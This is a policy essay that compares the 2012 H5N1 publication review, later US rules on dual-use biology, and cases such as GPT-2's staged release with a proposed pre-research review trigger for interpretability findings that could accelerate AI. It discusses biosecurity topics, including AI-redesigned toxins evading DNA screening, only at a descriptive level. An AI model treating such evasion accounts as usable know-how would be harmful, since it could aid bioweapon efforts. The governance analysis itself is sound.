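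Members also heard a stronger case for those benefits. Kawaoka believed his group had changed minds by explaining how few genetic changes separated viruses already circulating in birds from one that could spread between ferrets. Laboratories that knew which changes to look for might notice a dangerous strain earlier. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board also cited new evidence about the usefulness of tracking mutations, but did not say what it was. Some of the epidemiological information was confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much it should have counted.

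Health authorities might not have been able to act on this knowledge. Enemark quotes Paul Keim, the board's chairman, who had said earlier that he was "not confident at all" that surveillance could catch an emerging virus in time to stop it. The six dissenters raised the same problem in March.

The board's options had also changed. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that before the March meeting, officials had concluded that the December plan was too difficult to carry out. Members were still formally asked how much of the research to communicate, but in practice they had to choose between publishing all of it and none of it.

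A member could have voted differently in March without changing their mind about either paper. Someone who scored redaction 6, full publication 4 and complete suppression 3 would have voted for redaction in December and for full publication in March, when redaction was no longer an option. Some of the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper may therefore still have preferred redaction. A vote among all three options would have shown how many.

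Those involved disagreed about why the board reversed itself. The board's findings emphasise the new information. But Ken Berns, another member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international system existed for passing on the details and no agency would create one. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes the biologist Richard Ebright, a critic of the research, who also considered it a practical decision. He said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. The new information helps explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper, while the loss of the redaction option may have decided some votes on Fouchier's.

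### Why the board could not limit the details to vetted experts

US policy had no category for research that was partly open. The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the problem. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, therefore left most research unrestricted.

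The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government must classify the research, and the funding agency should decide whether to do so before it awards the money. The government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

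Imperiale and Casadevall describe the effect as a choice between open publication and classification, "and nothing in between". Classifying the H5N1 papers was impractical because the groups had already done the work in unclassified laboratories. Atlas pointed out that the United States also could not classify research by a Dutch group.

NSDD-189 limits the restrictions the government can impose, but authors and editors can still choose to leave details out. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because the researchers believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Later tests showed that one did. Other laboratories had been unable to check the claim or begin work on a treatment without the sequence. A journal could redact the H5N1 papers too, but it had no good way to decide who should receive the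 omitted details.

Berns (2014), in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, writes that no authority was "able and willing" to make that decision. One of the groups was Dutch, and scientists around the world read both journals. Some of the people who most needed the details worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds. A custodian would have had to check applicants from all these places, justify its refusals, and trust those it accepted not to pass the details on.

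Redaction would also have caused diplomatic problems. Enemark describes a 2011 agreement under which countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to benefit from the resulting research. Many H5N1 samples came from developing countries, which might have stopped sharing if rich countries kept useful findings to themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention creates a similar tension, because it forbids governments from helping anyone acquire biological weapons but also requires them to exchange biological knowledge for peaceful purposes. If a government hid the methods of such an experiment, others might also suspect it of having a weapons programme.

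As an alternative, Enemark proposes that a government license researchers to send the complete findings to a list of named people. The government would then pass the findings and the list to every government in the convention. This would reduce suspicion, but the sensitive details could easily leak because so many people would have them.

Although the NSABB had just recommended publication, all its members, including the six dissenters, agreed that there was a critical need for a workable way to share sensitive findings selectively. The majority expected other results to appear very soon that would be too dangerous to publish widely but that some researchers and health officials would need.

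### The Dutch government demands an export licence

The board's recommendation did not settle the matter for Fouchier, who also faced Dutch export controls. The dispute had surprised Dutch officials, and van der Bruggen (2015) explains in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that they thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. European Union rules controlled exports of certain viruses, including highly pathogenic H5 bird flu, and of the technical information needed to produce them. The government decided that sending the paper to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export.

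Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes him as saying that his group was convinced it did not need a permit. He could have faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 for publishing without one. He applied under protest after the government held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

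Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 May, and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. The Erasmus Medical Center nevertheless challenged the licence requirement in court, because the government could impose it again.

The rules exempted information already in the public domain and basic scientific research. Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied, since the methods were well known and the group only wanted to understand how flu spreads between mammals. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the paper went beyond known methods by identifying the changes that mattered, and added that *Science* would hardly have wanted a paper that didn't. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1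 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would need a permit too.

An appeal court in Amsterdam overturned the ruling on procedural grounds in mid-2015. The court held that there was no case to decide because Fouchier had received his licence. It did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed that the requirement still applied, and that a scientist who objected should go to court before applying for a licence.

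The Dutch approach had legal force, which the NSABB lacked, but it offered no more choice. Enemark points out that the government could only refuse the licence or allow full publication. The licence requirement also depended on where the information was sent. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although readers abroad could see it within minutes. Fouchier had already described his result to an international audience in Malta.

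### Did the review work?

People who think the review worked can point to how the board handled new information. It began with the cautious option, which it could later reverse, and changed its recommendation when the authors corrected a mistaken impression of the risk and gave better evidence of the benefit. The published paper was clearer as a result. The board also printed the dissenters' reasons alongside the majority's, so readers could see where the evidence was weak.

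Even so, the review came much too late. The NSABB said that researchers and funders should identify dual-use problems early, well before a manuscript is ready for publication. Ehrlich thinks the NIH should have noticed this project years earlier. Making a pathogen spread more easily was one of the seven kinds of experiment that the US National Academies had wanted reviewed in advance. Earlier reviewers could have changed the experiments, required a communication plan, or turned down the funding. By late 2011 the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced his finding, so the board could only influence how many details became public.

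According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's group was surprised that the experiment worked, so even a reviewer at the funding stage might have underestimated the danger. Van der Bruggen wanted researchers to reconsider the risks throughout a project, with help from a permanent advisory board. The US government adopted a policy of earlier review on the first day of the March meeting.

NSABB member Michael Osterholm, who directs the infectious disease centre CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, made a more serious complaint about the March meeting. On 12 April 2012 he wrote to Amy Patterson, an NIH official, that its agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to *Nature*. Osterholm said that most of the experts who spoke did similar flu research and had an interest in the decision. The organisers had not invited the independent scientists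 he suggested. Speakers claimed that the papers would help surveillance, but nobody who did front-line surveillance was there to say whether this was true. He called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended and, "dare I say, useless", though he thought it had influenced many members.

Osterholm also thought that removing the option of redaction only postponed the problem. He had heard at the meeting that Fouchier had another result that would raise the same concerns, and the board would have no better way to handle it.

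Osterholm's letter gives one side of the story, and Maher could not get a response from the NIH before publishing. Osterholm wrote it after losing the vote, but he said he still supported this kind of research. Parts of his complaint match the public record. The board's findings confirm that members heard from the authors and flu experts, and that six members doubted the benefit to surveillance. They do not list who spoke for or against publication, so they cannot show whether the speakers were balanced.

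The NIH also had a conflict of interest, whatever the organisers intended. It had paid for the research and helped run the board, and the head of the NIH institute that funded both groups was a non-voting board member. Ehrlich later argued that funders naturally want to see the results of work they thought important enough to support, and that they should have only a limited part in discussing those results.

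Secrecy made these suspicions harder to answer. Board members could not discuss the manuscripts, so they could not correct inaccurate leaks or reply to critics who had not read them. Ehrlich thinks this damaged the board's credibility. Some confidentiality was unavoidable, since debating the details in public would have defeated the purpose of redacting them. But the organisers could have published the list of speakers and explained how they chose them without revealing anything dangerous.

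On balance, the review improved the papers and produced a defensible decision about Kawaoka's. The decision on Fouchier's paper is much harder to judge, because board members disagreed about the basic facts and could not vote for the option they had all supported in December.

### A pathogen recipe and an interpretability insight

The NSABB feared that a terrorist or a rogue scientist would follow the instructions to make a particular virus. An interpretability paper is more likely to offer an idea that many companies could use in different ways. The work on induction heads, for instance, helped to inspire H3, but Fu and colleagues still had to design and train a new kind of layer. Under the board's test, a reviewer would probably have approved the induction heads paper as "not immediately enabling". That would have been reasonable, given how little the paper seems to have sped up AI progress.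 But the test covers only misuse, so a method that halved the cost of training would also pass.

Leaving out details also protects much less against a company than against a terrorist. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which found that a group's organisation and management strongly affect whether it can use what it has learned to make biological weapons. A group cannot easily acquire these from a paper, so missing instructions can be an obstacle. An AI company already has skilled engineers, computers and tests for comparing designs, so the idea alone is often enough.

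On the other hand, the possible harm from the flu papers was much easier to agree on. Everyone on the board thought a deliberately caused pandemic would be a disaster, and they argued about how likely the papers were to contribute to one. Members of an interpretability board might not even agree that faster AI progress is harmful. Before reviewing anything, the board would need to decide how much acceleration it would accept for a given gain in safety.

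Recipients would also have to be vetted differently. Vetting applicants for the H5N1 details would mainly mean checking for malicious intent and poor security. An interpretability researcher might pass both checks and still work for a company that would profit from the result. The custodian would therefore also have to enforce a promise not to use the result to advance capabilities, as Soares's proposed network would.

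The legal obstacle is smaller for AI companies. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research whose results scientists normally share, and excludes proprietary research. A company that pays for its own interpretability work can therefore show a result to ten outside researchers and nobody else. University researchers can also agree to hold something back. But a company that reviews its own findings has a different conflict of interest from the NIH's. It may gain by keeping a result from competitors while its own engineers use it, so withholding the result is not necessarily a sign of caution.

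Interpretability researchers need to agree on who would hold a sensitive result, and who could receive it, before they have one. The NSABB recommended restricted access in the hope that someone would arrange it, but three months later no one had, and the board had to decide without it. Researchers also need to ask for a review before they give a talk or post a preliminary note. After Fouchier announced his result, the board could still debate whether to withhold his methods, but if an interpretability researcher announces the main idea, there may be nothing left worth withholding.

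The NSABB's members could not settle their disagreement about Fouchier's virus by asking for another experiment, because the researchers had suspended that work and it would have carried its own risks. But interpretability reviewers who doubt that a finding would make training cheaper can ask a trusted team to try it on a small model. Even an imperfect test would give the reviewers a measurement to discuss, which the NSABB did not have when it split 12 to 6.

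## Review before publication or before the research: US rules from 2012 to 2026

The NSABB reviewed the H5N1 papers only after the experiments were finished. Over the next 14 years, the US government moved the main decision earlier, to when an agency decides whether to fund an experiment. Most of its new policies also changed the wording that determines which research requires special review.

### From the finished paper to the grant proposal

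The DURC policy of March 2012 applied to proposals for federally funded research on any of 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic H5N1. A proposal needed extra scrutiny if researchers could reasonably anticipate any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or helping it spread. If the project also met the NSABB's definition of DURC, the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and review a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could also refuse to fund the project. Epstein points out that this policy would have flagged the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage. But it applied the same standard to work that might start a pandemic as to work with far smaller dangers.

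| Date | Policy | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Set seven mandatory criteria for experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and added a review above the funding agency |
| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Told universities and other institutions how to oversee DURC |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
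| 2017 | P3CO framework, for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" | Replaced the named viruses with a description of the pathogen an experiment might produce |
| May 2024 | Combined policy on DURC and pandemic pathogens | Merged the earlier rules and covered pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal funding for some experiments that earlier policies only sent to review |

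The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, which had shipped live anthrax, overlooked old vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even leading laboratories make serious mistakes. The health department ended the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it adopted the P3CO framework.

Under the 2013 framework, the government would fund a project only if the researchers expected to share its findings broadly. Under the 2017 rules, they had to expect to communicate the findings "responsibly" instead, which left room to withhold details.

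The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the order superseded the agency's plans for carrying out the 2024 policy. The order also called for a replacement policy, which Reason (2025) reported that September had missed its deadline. The government issued the replacement on 20 July 2026.

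### A list of agents or a description of outcomes

A list is easy to apply, because researchers know whether they are working with anthrax, but it goes out of date. Soon after the health department issued its H5N1 framework, Chinese authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, and the department had to extend the framework to cover it.

In 2016 the NSABB proposed basing the trigger for review on an experiment's expected result, regardless of the organism the researchers started with. The trigger covered any experiment reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The government adopted this approach in 2017, and Epstein considers it a significant advance because research that starts with a harmless organism can still produce a dangerous one.

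A description of outcomes can cover a virus nobody has seen before, but people have to judge whether an experiment fits it. Epstein's example is a 2021 Senate hearing at which Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other over whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Paul insisted that it had and Fauci that it had not, but they were using the term differently. Paul meant work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required review under the 2017 framework. The NIH had decided that the research fell outside the framework. Epstein thinks the wording left that decision to the agency's judgement, though others could reasonably disagree with it.

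Small choices of wording can also leave large gaps in a policy. The 2024 policy covered modifications to "any pathogen", so it did not cover a dangerous organism made from a harmless microbe. It also did not cover one designed from scratch, which AI design tools might eventually make possible.

The 2017 policy exempted surveillance and vaccine development from review, even if they produced a pathogen that would otherwise need it. The 2024 policy removed these exemptions. Epstein agreed with the change because a worthy purpose does not make the pathogen safer, and researchers should have to show that the benefit justifies the risk. A rule requiring review of interpretability work would repeat the 2017 policy's mistake if it exempted safety research.

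### What can a researcher "reasonably anticipate"?

Some scientists objected to triggers based on what researchers could "reasonably anticipate", arguing that if they knew what an experiment would produce, they would not need to do it. In 2014, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka similarly warned that unexpected results make risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

Epstein replies that any review before an experiment has to rely on reasonably anticipating the result, since it makes no sense to finish a project to find out whether anyone should have started it.

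The 2024 policy defines an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider highly unlikely. It specifies whose judgement counts but not how likely the outcome must be, so two virologists could agree that an experiment has a 2% chance of producing a dangerous virus and still disagree about whether 2% is trivial.

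The NIH made the Wuhan grant less dependent on forecasts by adding a condition. If any of the modified viruses grew in culture to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one, the researchers had to stop and report it. A condition like this can catch a result that no reviewer predicted. It works only if the dangerous property is measurable, the researchers measure it in time, and they report what they find.

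### Pathogens that would not otherwise arise

The 2013 framework allowed researchers to create a virus only if natural evolution could also produce it. Epstein considers this the framework's most important criterion and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that might evolve anyway could help people prepare for it. If a virus would probably never exist outside the laboratory, the research has little protective value, and the virus could cause an outbreak only if someone released it by accident or on purpose.

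The 2017 version required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future human pandemic. This allowed for pandemics without a natural origin but ruled out purely speculative pathogens.

The 2024 policy dropped the principle while keeping the others almost word for word. It still required benefits to justify risks, so reviewers could reject a speculative project. But Epstein worried that researchers could justify any amount of risk by arguing that basic knowledge might one day prove immensely valuable. He accepts that argument for most basic research, where a failed project wastes only money and effort. For research that could cause a pandemic, he wants specific benefits that reviewers can weigh.

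The principle also applies to safety researchers who build something dangerous to study it. For example, an interpretability team might design a more capable model that reasons without writing anything readable, so that the team can develop tools for inspecting such models. The tools could be valuable if companies are likely to build these models anyway, but otherwise the team may create the problem the tools are meant to solve.

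### What the July 2026 policy prohibits and what it sends to review

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that make research with a biological agent potentially dangerous:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of vaccines
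- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The policy prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that "could potentially" do so may receive funding after an independent review body checks that it does not fall into the prohibited class. The H5N1 experiments aimed to make a virus spread between mammals, so they would probably be ineligible today, although reviewers could have approved them under the 2013 framework.

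Before applying for funding, a project's lead scientist must state in writing whether the work falls into either class. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. The national review body should then make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days for an expedited case. Each year it may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work does not need review. Without audits, a mistaken declaration could easily go unnoticed.

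Researchers must keep checking their work after they receive funding. If the work may have entered the prohibited class, they must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply even when a researcher fails to recognise that an unexpected result is dangerous, which is much harsher than punishing only those who hide such a result.

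The rules on publishing are milder. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" giving relevant manuscripts more scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Institutions have a firmer duty to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and a project's safety plan may require researchers to alert a publisher before submitting a manuscript. But the government still does not require journals to review finished papers for security risks, so a dangerous result that gets past the early checks may be published without another security review.

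The policy is less strict about purely computational research. Researchers may use software to design a new biological agent unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

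This distinction makes some sense in biology, because a laboratory still has to turn a design into an organism. Interpretability has no such step, since a researcher can find a cheaper way to run a model, test it and send it to an engineer entirely on a computer. A similar exemption would therefore cover the whole field.

### Scientists' criticism and the missing guidance

ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Many scientists disagree. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the distinction between prohibited and reviewable research "ambiguous as written" and objects to combining broad definitions with heavy penalties. The distinction depends on the phrases "substantial risk" and "could potentially", and the policy gives no probability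 for either.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

The projects that agencies paused under the 2025 executive order give some support to the complaint about breadth. According to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to pathogens. The new policy largely repeats the order's wording, so agencies could make similar choices again, though more precise guidance could prevent this.

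As far as public notices show, that guidance had still not been issued in early December 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for it, 120 days in one place (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). NIH committed to the earlier date in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) leaves potentially dangerous projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. In September, the biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were still inviting colleagues to improve a draft white paper on what the guidance should contain (Pandora Report, 2026).

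A researcher with a borderline project therefore risks severe penalties under definitions that nobody has yet explained in detail. The safest response is to avoid the whole area, including the harmless parts. An interpretability group could prevent this by writing worked examples before its review trigger takes effect, and by penalising only people who conceal a result or knowingly give a false answer.

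### A sample trigger for interpretability

An interpretability trigger could use a list of methods, such as sparse autoencoders and steering, or of components, such as attention heads. New researchers would find this easy to follow. But methods such as steering serve both safety and capabilities, so the list would catch a lot of harmless work and miss any new method. A description of outcomes fits the field better, perhaps with a short list of examples. Here is a possible version:

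> A project needs review if at least one of three experienced model engineers thinks it has at least a 5% chance of producing a qualifying finding. A finding qualifies if an engineer could put it to use within six months, without a further discovery, and if it either cuts the computation needed to train or run a large language model by at least 10% without making it perform worse, or improves the model's performance as much as 10% more computation would. This applies whatever the project's purpose, its method or the size of the model it studies.

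The figures are only starting points, meant to replace "non-trivial likelihood" with a threshold people can debate precisely. A group that feared a much larger capability gain could choose a lower probability. The trigger covers only general acceleration, so any group using it would need a separate rule for findings that help someone remove a model's safeguards.

An easy case is a project to find which layers of a large open model contribute little to its answers. Suppose skipping such layers in similar models has saved about 15% of the computation. All three engineers expect the same saving here, and the code change would take a day, so the project needs review. The reviewers might still approve it within minutes, because the method is already public and one more example would add little.

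A study of superposition in a medium-sized model is harder to judge. Two engineers put the chance of a usable saving at 1%, because most basic research produces none. The third puts it at 10%, because a better way of storing concepts could make models much cheaper. The project goes to review solely because of the third engineer's estimate, even though the average of the three is 4%.

The reviewers need a measurement to settle this disagreement. They could let the project start under a condition like the one in the Wuhan grant. If any experiment showed a saving of 10% or more, the team would have to pause and report it before telling anyone outside the project. This would let the team do most of its work without interruption.

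Neither the trigger nor the condition would have caught the induction heads paper, because it didn't offer a more efficient design that anyone could measure or use. Without the six-month requirement, the trigger might have caught the paper, but it would also cover much of the field's basic research, just as the phrase "could potentially" may cover much of microbiology. Since the paper probably had little effect on AI progress, it seems acceptable to miss others like it in order to leave most basic research alone. That would change if a similar insight quickly led to a large gain in efficiency.

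### An early checkpoint for work that takes weeks

US biology policy is enforced mostly through federal grants, but AI companies pay for their own interpretability research. Epstein explains that only a law passed by Congress can restrict what people do with private money. An existing law on dangerous pathogens might cover privately funded biology, but courts could find a definition based on outcomes too vague to enforce. A law based on engineers' probability estimates would face the same objection. For now, companies and research groups would have to adopt an early checkpoint voluntarily.

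It would also have to be fast. A 90-day review adds about 6% to a four-year project. For a six-week interpretability project, 6% is about two and a half days.

In a company, the best time to review a finding is probably when someone requests the computing power to test it in a large model. Someone already has to approve that request, so the company would not need a new procedure. Most ideas fail in small models and never reach this stage. Those that do are more likely to matter, and engineers may not know that a finding is worth using until they see the large test. The reviewer should not be the person who would use the result to train the next model.

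Projects that never need much computing power would bypass this checkpoint. Researchers could answer the trigger's questions in a few lines when they start such a project, and a reviewer could check a random quarter of the negative answers, as the US policy permits. A group that starts 40 projects a year would then check about ten at most. Funders could ask researchers outside companies the same questions in grant applications. People who work alone without funding would have to ask an experienced colleague.

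Stephen Casper advises that work too risky to publish is often better not done, and a review before the research starts gives researchers a chance to follow that advice. The 2013 H5N1 framework came close to making this a rule, since it limited funding to research whose results the scientists expected to share broadly. Researchers who follow the advice don't have to keep a secret and can spend their time on work they can publish. The advice is less convincing for a project such as a reliable deception detector, which a few safety teams could use privately even if publishing it would help others train stronger models.

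A team cannot always foresee what it will find, but before it starts, it can ask whether it would be willing to publish the finding it hopes for. If it would not, it can ask whether a safer method could answer the same question. The US biology rules from 2013 to 2024 all required researchers to show that no such method existed. An interpretability team, for example, might be able to study deception in a small model trained to deceive, without looking for general ways to make large models learn faster.

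## How long withholding a result delays its use

Researchers who withhold a finding can only delay its use by others. The delay ends when someone leaks the finding or another group discovers it independently.

A simple model gives a sense of how long that might take. Suppose n groups could each make the discovery, and each does so at the same constant monthly rate h. The average wait until one of them succeeds is

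1 / (n × h)

If 10 groups each have a 2% chance per month of finding the result, the average wait until one of them does is 1 / (10 × 0.02), or about five months. If every group works twice as fast, the wait falls to two and a half months. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for interpretability findings.

| Groups | Monthly rate for each | Average wait | Chance that nobody has found it after six months |
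|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 25 months | 79% |
| 10 | 2% | 5 months | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 2.5 months | 9% |
| 20 | 4% | 1.25 months | Under 1% |

Leaks shorten the wait. Suppose 30 people know the finding, 1% of them change employers each month, and one in ten of those who move passes it on. Leaks then raise the combined rate from 20% to 23% a month, and the average wait falls from 5 months to about 4.3.

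In practice, the rate of discovery rises as a field gets closer to a result, and it jumps when people learn that there is something to find. If a company announces that it has halved its training costs but doesn't say how, its competitors learn that the method is worth looking for.

A group that rediscovers the finding may also keep it secret. In the example with 10 groups at 2%, only about two would have found it on their own after a year. Withholding can therefore slow the field as a whole for much longer than five months if nobody publishes.

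### GPT-2: a replication within six months

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions, because it was worried about misuse. It released the others in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models got larger.

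By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it did not say how many had reproduced the largest version. Five replications in six months is about 0.8 a month, and at that rate the first would take a little more than a month on average. A new idea should take longer to rediscover, because these groups were repeating work that OpenAI had already described in a paper.

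That same month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, their own version of the largest model. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done much of the work, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model whose developers had also withheld their largest versions. OpenAI had not published full details of its training data, so the students assembled their own. Their model still performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

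OpenAI's caution kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months. OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers. A Cornell team found that people rated text from the largest model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of that model's output. In November, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but that does not show whether the delay prevented any.

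The cost of reproducing GPT-2 also fell quickly. Training it cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a developer quoted by Simon Willison (2026) can now train a slightly better model for about $73. A finding that only rich companies can afford to reproduce today may be within a student's budget in a few years.

### The botulinum toxin: outsiders needed the strain

Rediscovery is much harder when outsiders lack the material they need. In October 2013, California health department scientists withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin, and they also controlled the bacterial strain that produced it. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, they wanted to stop anyone from making the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed.

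NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the strain in 2011, to test existing treatments, and received it only in January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, repeatedly asked for the sequence. He said that Stephen Arnon, who led the California team, told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. To prevent leaks, Arnon's team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information, and he warned the journal that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law.

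*Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014) published the sequence on 11 December 2014, less than a year after other laboratories had the strain. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, and Rummel was a co-author. CIDRAP later reported that the agency's scientists already knew of preliminary CDC results showing that an existing antitoxin worked.

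The California team was waiting for a defence that already existed, and its restrictions on the strain delayed the test that would have shown this. The team still had some reason for caution. The review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise standard toxins.

Paul Keim, the former NSABB chairman, approved of redacting the papers but complained that other scientists then had to sequence the genome again. He thought the California team could have shared it confidentially. He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party or setting a date for its release, to stop researchers from using secrecy against their competitors.

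### Protein design: a quick patch and a slow publication

Microsoft researchers later used a third party of this kind. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that free AI tools could redesign toxic proteins such as ricin, changing their sequence while keeping a similar predicted structure. Companies that make DNA to order check for sequences resembling known dangerous ones, but thousands of redesigned versions of ricin got past the screening software at two major suppliers. The researchers worked only on computers, so they did not show that the new proteins would be toxic.

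Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team kept the flaw confidential until a patch was in use, which is the usual practice for software flaws. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said all the major screening platforms had a patch within two weeks. The team then tested the patched software on variants of 72 proteins. It told the DNA synthesis industry about the problem around July 2024, posted a preprint that December, and published in *Science* in October 2025.

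The speed of the first patch mattered because anyone could have used the same free tools. If 10 other groups each have a 2% chance of finding a flaw in a given month, there is about a 90% chance that none of them finds one within two weeks. Over the ten months that the team worked confidentially, that chance falls to 14%.

Wittmann said deciding what to publish took one and a half to two years. Experts gave the team contradictory advice, and the reviewers at *Science* asked for details it had left out. The team settled on managed access through IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. The restricted material has three levels: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code that produced them.

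Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. If IBBIS refuses a request, it gives reasons, and the applicant can reply. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the risk subsides and for choosing a new custodian if IBBIS cannot continue. The Microsoft team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this. In 2012 the NSABB wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 details, but nobody had set one up.

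The team restricted only information that would help an attacker more than public information already did, so it could publish much more data in *Science* than in the preprint. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) similarly proposes tiered access to tools that someone could misuse, partly to make it possible to oversee their use. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, also plans stricter checks for users of the riskier parts of its research platform.

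Managed access gives limited protection, since the *Science* paper discloses the basic finding and a skilled attacker could rebuild the code from free tools. The restrictions mainly force attackers to spend time rebuilding it. Similar restrictions could delay the use of an interpretability tool that took a year to build, or of a large collection of results about a model's components. They would do little to delay the use of an insight that fits in a sentence, such as which layer can be removed from a model.

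### Why interpretability secrets may not last

Interpretability groups often work on the same questions, as two did with sparse autoencoders. Researchers who choose projects from the same public list of open problems will sometimes reach the same answer. A team that withholds a finding may know how many groups publish on the subject, but not how many companies are studying it privately.

Outsiders also have much of the material they need to find a withheld result themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and examine it as closely as they like. Withholding a finding about a closed model such as Claude may delay its use for longer, but only if the finding does not also hold in open models.

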